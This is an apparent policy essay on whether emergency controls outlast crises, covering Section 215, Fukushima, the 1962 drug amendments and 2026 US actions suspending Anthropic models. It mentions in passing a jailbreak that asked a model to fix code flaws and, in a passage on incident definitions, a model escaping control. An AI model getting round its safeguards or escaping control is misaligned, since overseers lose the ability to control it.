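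A government can get better evidence by loosening a rule in a limited setting, such as a few hospitals or one type of model, and watching what happens. It can also write the conditions for loosening the rule into the original law. For example, if a restriction exists because a model can find software flaws, the restriction could end once defenders have had the model for a year and independent testers find that it no longer breaks into well-maintained systems. The safer default for powers that would most help someone seize control of the country is to let them expire unless someone outside the agency finds that the danger remains.

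## Overcorrection after past crises

Much of the fear that governments will never loosen AI controls comes from what they did after earlier disasters. A response to a crisis is an *overcorrection* if it causes more harm than it prevents. Sometimes a government keeps emergency powers after the emergency ends. It also sometimes restricts a dangerous technology in a way that exposes people to a different danger, which can kill them even if nobody gains power from the restriction.

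### The ratchet

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economist Robert Higgs, attributes the growth of the US government in the twentieth century mainly to crises, especially the two world wars and the Great Depression. In his model, government expands when a crisis begins, stays large while it lasts and shrinks afterwards, but not to its original size. Higgs called this the *ratchet effect*.

Part of the explanation is legal. Wartime powers survive in statutes, court rulings and administrative decisions, where later officials can reuse them. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, as Econlib's *Government Growth* points out. President Truman declared a national emergency in 1950 because of the Korean War, and the government later used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam. Congress did not vote to end it until 1976, according to Good Authority's *Will governments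 use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*. Higgs also thought that crises change people's beliefs about what governments should do.

The thesis is easier to illustrate than to test. When Bryan Caplan defended it on Econlib (2014) with charts of government spending, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that the charts contradicted Higgs, because the war had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Federal employment in the United States doesn't fit the thesis very well either. It rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so there are now fewer federal employees per person.

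Higgs answers that spending and staff are poor measures of power. That is fair, since a nationwide surveillance programme may need only a few hundred people. But it makes the thesis hard to refute, because anyone who searches the statute book after a crisis will find some power that survived.

A measure adopted in a crisis can outlast it without being a mistake. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and has kept it because it prevents most bank runs. Calling a measure an overcorrection requires evidence that it did more harm than good, as well as that it lasted.

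### The Reichstag Fire Decree

The extreme case is Germany in 1933. On the night of 27 February, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, an arsonist set fire to the parliament building in Berlin. The next day President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree at the cabinet's request. It suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, let the police read letters and hold people without charge, and allowed the national government to take over the German states. Police arrested thousands of Communists within days. In March, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The emergency decree had no end date and stayed in force until Germany's defeat in 1945.

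Most historians now think Marinus van der Lubbe, the young Dutchman whom police caught in the building, acted alone, though they long argued about it. How much the decree contributed to the dictatorship is less clear. German governments had relied heavily on emergency decrees since 1930, and Hitler already had a large private army, so he might have destroyed the republic without this decree. But it made the arrests legal, which mattered to policemen and judges who were used to following the law.

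The constitution let parliament demand the repeal of any emergency decree, but this safeguard was useless once Hitler's coalition had a majority and many of his opponents were in prison or in hiding.

### Telephone records after 11 September

The American government's collection of telephone records is a much milder case, but more useful for AI policy because it happened in a stable democracy and Congress had included a sunset clause. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to order businesses to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005.

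The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records on the president's authority in late 2001. A secret court first approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act in May 2006 and renewed its approval about every 90 days. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), by the chairman of a federal oversight board, describes how the programme worked. The NSA received nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies, including the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analysts could then see the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If every telephone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single suspicious number would lead to about a million others.

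| Date | What happened to Section 215 |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Congress passes it, with expiry at the end of 2005 |
| December 2005 to March 2006 | Congress extends it twice for a few weeks, then to the end of 2009 |
| May 2006 | The secret court approves bulk collection under it |
| December 2009 to May 2011 | Congress extends it four more times, finally to 1 June 2015 |
| June 2013 | *The Guardian* reveals the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden |
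| January 2014 | The oversight board recommends ending the programme |
| June 2015 | It lapses for a day, and Congress then renews it without bulk collection |
| March 2020 | It lapses again |

The sunset clause made Congress keep voting, as designed, but four of the extensions came while the programme was secret. Some members had access to classified briefings, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the government's written explanation with the rest of the House. The secret court did not issue an opinion explaining its legal reasoning until August 2013, more than seven years after it first approved the programme.

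Supporters of the programme later argued that Congress had approved the court's interpretation when it renewed the law. Techdirt (2014) reported that the oversight board rejected this argument. Sunset clauses therefore have an unexpected weakness, because officials can treat a renewal as consent to something most legislators had never heard of.

The board was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members. The commission that investigated the 2001 attacks had proposed a board of this kind in 2004, but its seats were not all filled until May 2013, a few days before the leak. In 2014 the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons. The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. Records of almost every call in the country could be "relevant" to an investigation only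 if the word had no limits. The law covered records that companies already had, but the NSA demanded new ones every day. And the law allowed only the FBI to obtain records.

The board also could not identify any threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify only one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack.

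The harm is harder to assess. Medine said that the board had seen no evidence of bad faith and none of the programme's breaches of the rules involved significant intentional misuse. They happened because the system was large and complicated. Officials had a map of the nation's private contacts for years and apparently did not use it against their opponents, which might reassure someone who worries mainly about tyranny. But a later government might have used it that way, and people who think someone is recording their calls may avoid contacting a journalist or a lawyer. Nobody has a good measure of either the risk of later abuse or the effect on people's willingness to make such calls.

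The board split three to two over ending the programme, although all five members supported ten of its twelve recommendations. Defenders argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test of the programme's value. After an attack abroad, for example, the records could help rule out accomplices in the United States, and a country might want them for the same reason people buy fire insurance. This argument is reasonable for a programme with a short history, but later evidence counts against it. A smaller successor programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019, and the board found that it had given the FBI new information only twice.

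Change was slow even after the report. President Obama narrowed the searches but kept the programme running while he asked Congress for a new law. A year later the board listed its recommendation to end bulk collection as "not implemented", as EFF, a digital rights group, noted. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and required a court order for searches based on a specific number. Bulk collection stopped that November.

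The NSA closed the successor programme in early 2019, after technical faults had given the agency records it had no right to receive. Congress then failed to agree on further reforms, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 except for investigations already under way.

Much of the expansion was therefore reversed, but it took 14 years to end bulk collection and 18 for the underlying power to lapse. The leak and the sunset clause probably both mattered. Before the leak, the votes did little to restrain the programme because few people knew what was at stake. Without the expiry date, the programme's supporters in the Senate could have blocked reform by doing nothing, whereas in 2015 doing nothing meant losing the whole power. Most of the PATRIOT Act's other temporary powers no longer had an expiry date, because in March 2006 Congress had made permanent 14 of the 16 that were due to expire.

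### States of emergency in many countries

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) tried to measure how often emergency powers damage a democracy, which single cases can't show. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, they found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent.

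*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes how the two political scientists measured erosion. They used ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. The ratings contained 54 cases in which a democracy had declined substantially or broken down. The researchers combined these with two sources of data on declared emergencies, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

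They also reported that 86 per cent of the democracies in which a serious decline coincided with an emergency went on to collapse. But most serious declines end in collapse. Other researchers who used the same institute's ratings counted 96 such declines between 1900 and 2019, with or without an emergency, and about 80 per cent (all but 19) ended in breakdown. The periods and definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that emergencies matter more for whether a decline begins than for how it ends.

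Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and riots or a failed coup could cause both an emergency and a decline. Controlling for national income solves neither problem. The 2019 title reflects this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared after domestic man-made events were linked to democratic decline, while those declared after natural disasters were not. Natural disasters are a useful test because politicians can't arrange them. If emergency powers were harmful in themselves, some decline should follow earthquakes and floods too. However, a flood usually affects one region for a few weeks and gives leaders little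 excuse to arrest people, so the powers used may have been weaker. A major AI attack would be closer to the man-made kind, particularly if the government could blame it on domestic enemies.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* also doubts that declared emergencies are the main problem. It tentatively concludes that terrorism undermines democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of a repressive state apparatus and by corrupting democratic politics. This fits the telephone records case, in which the database mattered much more than any formal emergency declaration. For AI, this suggests paying more attention to the permanent inspectorate a government builds after a disaster than to the emergency order it issues in the first week.

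Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examined how soon civil liberties and institutions returned to their earlier level after 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, but some took a long time and some may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. This is still only a correlation, but it is harder to attribute to a leader's bad intentions, since most constitutions are older than the leaders who use them.

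Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies during the Covid-19 pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a better rule of law raised the risk. The most likely explanation is that a dictator rarely needs to break the law to close a city, while a government under real legal limits can easily exceed them when it acts in a hurry. Permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk, although one might expect a government with wide legal powers to have less need to break the law. An AI emergency law that grants generous powers may therefore not stop frightened officials from breaking it.

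### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan's response to the Fukushima accident may have killed more people than the accident did. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. Within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped, mostly because operators shut them for routine inspections and could not get permission to restart. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity, and utilities replaced it with imported fossil fuels, which cost more.

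Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and much less in others, largely because some utilities had depended more on nuclear power. The economists first measured how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, then examined whether deaths in very cold weather increased more where prices had risen more. They compared each region with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as an older population or a colder climate.

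Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. "Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" (2019) found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. It estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

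For comparison, the evacuation killed about 1,230 people, many of them elderly, and one projection puts eventual deaths from radiation at about 130. Neidell and colleagues conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident itself. The city estimate is higher than the deaths from either the evacuation or radiation, but lower than their combined total of about 1,360. The national estimate is well above that total. The abstract of the later journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports the deaths in cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

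There are other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. World fuel prices and a weaker yen also made electricity more expensive after 2011, so the halt caused only part of the increase. The government asked people to save electricity, which could have reduced heating even if prices had not risen. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the air pollution from burning more fossil fuels.

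A more basic problem is that the 2011 accident was over by the time Japan decided whether to restart its other reactors. The halt could not save that accident's victims, so it should be judged by the accidents it might have prevented. If another accident would have killed 1,360 people, the halt had to lower the chance of one in those four years by 94 percentage points to make up for the 1,280 deaths attributed to the halt, which is hard to believe. But if an accident near Tokyo could have killed 50,000, a reduction of about 3 points would have been enough, or about 9 points using the national estimate of deaths from the halt.

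So the halt probably caused more deaths than it prevented, unless a far worse accident was fairly likely. Keeping only the most exposed reactors closed would have removed much of the danger while doing less harm. Officials under public pressure may struggle to defend such a selective rule, since few people would connect a death in a cold flat with a closed power station.

### The drug amendments of 1962

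Critics make a similar argument about American medicines, on a much larger scale. From 1957, companies in Europe and elsewhere sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to accept the manufacturer's evidence that the drug was safe.

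Congress responded in 1962 by unanimously passing the Kefauver-Harris amendments. A 1938 law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and the amendments also required them to prove that it worked. Under the old law, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments required the agency's approval and gave it more control over drug trials.

Much of the 1962 drug law had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry's prices, advertising and ineffective products for years, and his bill would probably have failed without the disaster. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy and has caused deaths for six decades. Their first claim is largely right about the requirement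 to prove that a drug works, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. But it understates how much the rest of the law would have helped. The manufacturer had given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans through doctors in loosely supervised "trials", and the new rules made that much harder.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost of the 1962 drug amendments. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier period to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he then compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the loss of effective drugs that never arrived. He valued the drugs by what people had been willing to pay for new ones.

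According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, but did not reduce the share of new drugs that were ineffective. Weaker competition added $50 million a year to what consumers paid. The net cost in avoidable sickness and death was $300 million to $400 million a year, at a time when a dollar bought several times what it does now.

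Drug discovery might have slowed even if Congress had done nothing. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, and thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful anyway. Economists later tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. This suggests that regulation accounted for a substantial part of the American decline, but much less than a simple comparison before and after 1962 implies. Britain also had some regulation, since it introduced safety reviews after thalidomide.

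Another objection is that willingness to pay is a poor guide to whether a medicine works. Patients often credit a drug for a recovery that would have happened without it, and doctors had been prescribing ineffective products for years. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Under Peltzman's method, the law's removal of such products counts as little benefit if customers were content with them.

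A 1977 Cato Institute review reported that policymakers had given estimates like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception", and found no obvious way to decide who was right. Fifty years later, the direction of Peltzman's result looks sound, but its size remains doubtful. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economics paper, finds that faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. Loosening a rule in an emergency can therefore save lives.

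The amendments are still the basis of American drug regulation. People with AIDS campaigned in the 1980s for quicker access to experimental treatments, and in 1992 the FDA created a faster approval route for drugs against serious diseases. This was easier to achieve than repeal because dying patients could name the drugs they wanted. Most people who would have benefited from Peltzman's missing drugs never knew those drugs might have existed.

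Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, compare the debate over the "drug lag" with current arguments about AI regulation and innovation. The comparison is useful when a rule delays an AI system that would find new medicines, but it works less well for catastrophic misuse. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people who never used the model.

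### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons are also a case of too little control. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it provided no inspectors or system for verifying compliance. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

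The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

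The known deaths are far fewer than either Peltzman's critics or his supporters would attribute to drug regulation, but they are a poor measure of the danger, because the programme prepared weapons that could have killed millions if anyone had used them.

Inspectors might not have stopped the programme. In 1972 the Soviet government would almost certainly have refused to admit them, so insisting on inspections might have meant no treaty at all. Biological weapons are also easy to hide, because the equipment used to make them can also make vaccines. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had sweeping rights to search Iraq, but they still took four years to get the government to admit that it had produced biological weapons. They succeeded partly by tracing imports of far more growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could use.

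Members of the convention later spent years negotiating a verification system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. People now make a similar objection to inspecting AI data centres, and Iraq suggests that it is partly right. Inspections there did not find everything quickly, but they made a secret programme harder to maintain, an obstacle that the Soviet programme did not face for almost two decades.

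This case suggests that a light agreement may not always be a safe place to begin with AI. The convention reassured governments that had stopped making biological weapons, while one of its main sponsors kept making them. Similarly, an unverified pause in AI development could put honest developers behind dishonest ones.

### How the choice of cases misleads

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often governments overcorrect. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of emergencies examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. All five were stable democracies that later declined, and emergency powers or similar measures played a part in each. Hungary, for example, has had emergencies since 2015 over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, sometimes more than one at once. But the researchers chose these countries because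 they had declined, and the institute says many democracies have come through emergencies unharmed.

Suppose that 7 of 100 democracies with a state of emergency decline, compared with 16 of 400 without one. The rates are 7 and 4 per cent, so emergencies are associated with a 75 per cent higher risk of decline, the same as in Lührmann and Rooney's study. Someone who studies only the seven countries that had an emergency and declined will find a plausible story about emergency powers in each, but will miss the 93 countries that had an emergency and did not decline.

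A better method is to compare each democracy that declined with a similar one that did not. Van Lit uses "autocratic counterfactuals", his term for real countries that avoided decline but closely resembled a declining democracy in every institutional respect except one. This matching can show which institutions might have made the difference, although two countries with similar courts and parliaments may still have very different leaders.

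The same mistake can favour strict control. Disasters are rare, so a quiet period usually follows one whatever the government does, and officials can credit their new powers for it. After 2001, supporters of the PATRIOT Act could point out that no attack on the same scale had followed, although the telephone programme had contributed almost nothing to that. Successful controls are also easy to miss, because the harm they prevent never happens. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is famous only because other countries approved it. If every regulator had refused the drug, hardly anyone would remember it, and critics might now list it among the medicines that cautious officials kept from patients.

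Hindsight also distorts how people judge individual decisions. In September 2001 American officials did not know whether more attacks were coming, and a few months of broad surveillance might have been reasonable given what they knew. Continuing it was much harder to defend in 2011, when they had ten years of results. An emergency measure can therefore be a good decision at first and become an overcorrection later, even if the measure itself does not change.

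### Which measures ended

The table compares six measures, including the martial law that South Korea's president declared in December 2024.

| Measure | End date | Who could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag Fire Decree | None | President, or parliament on paper | Lasted until 1945 |
| US emergency of 1950 | None | President or Congress | Congress voted to end it in 1976 |
| Bulk telephone records | None for the programme, but the law expired regularly | President, courts or Congress | Ended in 2015 |
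| Halt to Japan's reactors | None | Government and regulators, with local consent | Restarts under new rules from 2015 |
| 1962 drug amendments | None | Congress | Still law, with faster routes added |
| South Korean martial law | None | Parliament | Ended within hours |

Six famous cases are too few to prove a pattern, and they also suffer from the selection problem. But they help explain how an end date changes what happens when politicians cannot agree, which is most of the time. Truman's emergency lasted a quarter of a century partly because nobody had to vote to continue it. Section 215 had an end date, and it lapsed in 2020 because nobody could assemble a majority to renew it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has suggested going further by requiring a larger majority each time a legislature renews an emergency power.

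Measures are also easier to reverse when the people they harm know about the harm and have some influence. Japanese utilities were losing money on idle reactors and paying for imported fuel, so they pressed for permission to restart. AIDS patients organised, but telephone customers could not object to a programme they had never heard of. Under strict AI controls, a licensed developer would complain loudly about a delay, but a patient whose treatment arrived five years late because of a rule on AI research would probably never find out that the rule was the reason.

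Above all, somebody outside the executive has to be able to check its use of emergency powers. Peltz found that leaders were less likely to abuse these powers when there was an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. The legal right to intervene is not enough. South Korea's constitution lets a majority of parliament end martial law, much as Germany's let parliament cancel emergency decrees in 1933, but South Korean legislators could still reach the chamber. Crowds gathered outside, parliamentary staff obstructed the troops, and some soldiers hesitated. A few hours after the president declared martial law, 190 of the 300 members met and voted unanimously to end it. If he had commanded robots trained to obey him, the legislators might never have got into the building.

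## Limiting the powers that regulators hold

The US government twice used strong legal powers against Anthropic in 2026, and Congress had written neither with AI models in mind. Neither episode came close to dictatorship, but together they are the best evidence so far of how officials in a democracy behave when they have power over AI and few rules for using it.

### The Pentagon contract

In summer 2024 the Department of Defense agreed to use Anthropic's model Claude for classified work such as intelligence analysis. The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that find, track and kill a target with no human involved. The Trump administration kept both limits when it expanded the contract to as much as $200 million in 2025. That autumn, a newly confirmed official decided that the department needed the model for "all lawful use". Anthropic gave up many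 other restrictions but kept those two. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, gave this account in a Hoover Institution interview in March 2026.

"Lawful" covers more than most people would expect. American agencies may buy commercial data, such as the phone locations that weather apps collect, and combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Most people have avoided such scrutiny only because analysts lack the time. An AI system could do the work of millions of analysts, so Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with AI, and Ball agreed.

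The department could have ended the contract, but it instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The designation, in early March, was narrower and still let contractors use Claude outside their work for the department. Ball thought even this could reshape the industry. He wondered whether Microsoft would be the company it is today if the Pentagon had done the same to Windows in the early 1990s.

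Anthropic sued, arguing that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment and procurement law. Axios reported that federal judge Rita Lin soon granted a preliminary injunction, which paused the designation, and that a parallel case continued in Washington.

### Two models offline

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licences or permits for releasing AI models.

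This disclaimer protects companies less than it seems to. It limits only what one section of the order authorises, so the government's other powers remain. A standard clause at the end also prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. It had released Fable to the public only that week (Associated Press, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

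The letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the order was a gross overreaction. But this account comes from the company whose product was suspended, and the government has not published its own.

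The most likely legal basis for the directive is a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as this directive.

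Fable and Mythos returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then OpenAI had changed its plans at the government's request. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. No rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does.

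### What the government has not disclosed

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

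The June directive is just as obscure. In the days after the shutdown, Just Security found that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Ball could not tell which officials had demanded the shutdown or how serious the jailbreak was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says a report from Amazon "apparently" led to the decision.

This secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the government abused its power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a severe critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The same letter could have come from an official with genuine evidence of a serious danger or from one who wanted to punish a company whose leaders donate to Democrats.

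Future abuse would be just as hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while refusing the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested release its own. On the other side of politics, the free-market James Madison Institute worries that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which could come to include limits on what a model may tell people.

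### Is a vague law worse than none?

In a March essay on the Pentagon dispute, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that vague terms in AI safety laws, such as "catastrophic risk", would give a future authoritarian a weapon. A president with the power to stop any model that posed a "catastrophic risk" might, for example, apply the term to a model that helped people organise a general strike.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, responded the same month to a related accusation from the investor Marc Andreessen, that people had favoured government control of AI until they got it. Wiblin said that a government's methods and aims matter, as well as how much control it has. Someone who wants a fire chief to be able to close streets for safety can still object if the chief closes them at random and takes bribes to let people through.

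This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but Wiblin was not replying to Patel, and much of Patel's worry remains. The people who give a fire chief this power cannot choose every later chief. They can only write down when a chief may close a street, which a vague law does not do.

The June shutdown is a better argument against Patel's position, because officials took two models away from the public without needing an AI safety law. They had already used a procurement label meant for foreign adversaries, and then they probably used an export law meant for weapons. A legislature that passes no AI law for fear of abuse leaves these older powers in place, and they are at least as vague as the terms Patel objects to.

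In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball thinks the action against Anthropic was arbitrary because no law limited the politicians in the way that law limits the FDA. He imagines a country with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company releases a cancer drug that is lethal at slightly too high a dose, and skips the government's voluntary safety review. A few patients end up in hospital, and angry officials ban the drug indefinitely. The real FDA can refuse a drug only on grounds that Congress has listed. It has to explain its objections in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts.

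The government probably did have statutory authority, but under a statute that let it act privately and with wide discretion. A new AI law would therefore have to both create a fair procedure and stop officials from avoiding it by sending another export control letter. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override for any restriction on a model, regardless of the legal power that officials use.

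### Capture by industry

Some critics expect even well-drafted powers to serve the companies they cover (*regulatory capture*). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing AI safety advocates of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

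Capture can mean that large companies use rules to keep out small ones. Anthropic's proposals show little sign of this. The one it published in June would exempt start-ups, because it would cover only developers that exceed a compute threshold and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

There is better evidence that large companies can soften the rules for themselves. Three senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* summarises. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. It also pushed for companies to publish more about their systems' risks, so it was not only asking for less regulation. Still, a company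 that can delay a bill that would regulate it could probably influence the agency that the bill would create.

Each extra hearing or legal test imposed on a regulator protects a company from an abusive president, but also gives the company's lawyers another chance to wear down an honest official. Anthropic can afford years of litigation that a small agency might not be able to.

### Listed risks

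A law can limit officials to acting on a few named dangers. Amodei lists four categories of risk and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such a list makes it harder for officials to block a model because of its politics, which is a realistic danger under a president who has issued an order against "woke AI".

But a list would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the government's apparent concern was hacking, which is on every serious list. Almost any capable model can find some software flaw, so the law also needs to specify how much danger is enough to justify a shutdown.

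Precise definitions are difficult to write. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). For AI, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which could include trivial mishaps. Anthropic's June proposal counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it could miss a model that had escaped but not yet hurt anyone.

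Lists also go out of date. Anthropic's list includes biological weapons but not chemical ones. If an agency can add new dangers by itself, the list no longer limits its power much, but if only Congress can add them, the law may be years late.

### Independent testers and regulatory markets

Another safeguard is to separate the people who judge whether a model is dangerous from the officials who can block it. A president who wanted to punish a company would then need a tester willing to produce a false report.

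Ball takes a version of this idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposes *regulatory markets*, in which elected politicians decide how much risk the public should accept. The government oversees private regulators, which compete to find the best way to keep companies within that limit. Ball thinks politicians are reasonably good at deciding what is fair but badly placed to judge a jailbreak, especially if they have only a few days and already dislike the company.

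Competition between regulators could easily go wrong, because AI companies that choose their own regulators have a reason to pick the most lenient. Anthropic's June proposal calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate the testers and assign the best ones to companies at random, at least in important cases. It also suggests paying the testers from a common industry fund. These are sensible ideas, but they give some power back to the government. Officials could give better ratings to testers who report what the president wants to hear.

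A tester also needs enough time and some influence over whether a model is released. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require a government evaluation of every frontier model before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed the deadline, the developer could release it anyway. An administration that wanted weak control could defeat such a law by understaffing the testing office. Without a deadline, however, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the test.

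### Written reasons and court review

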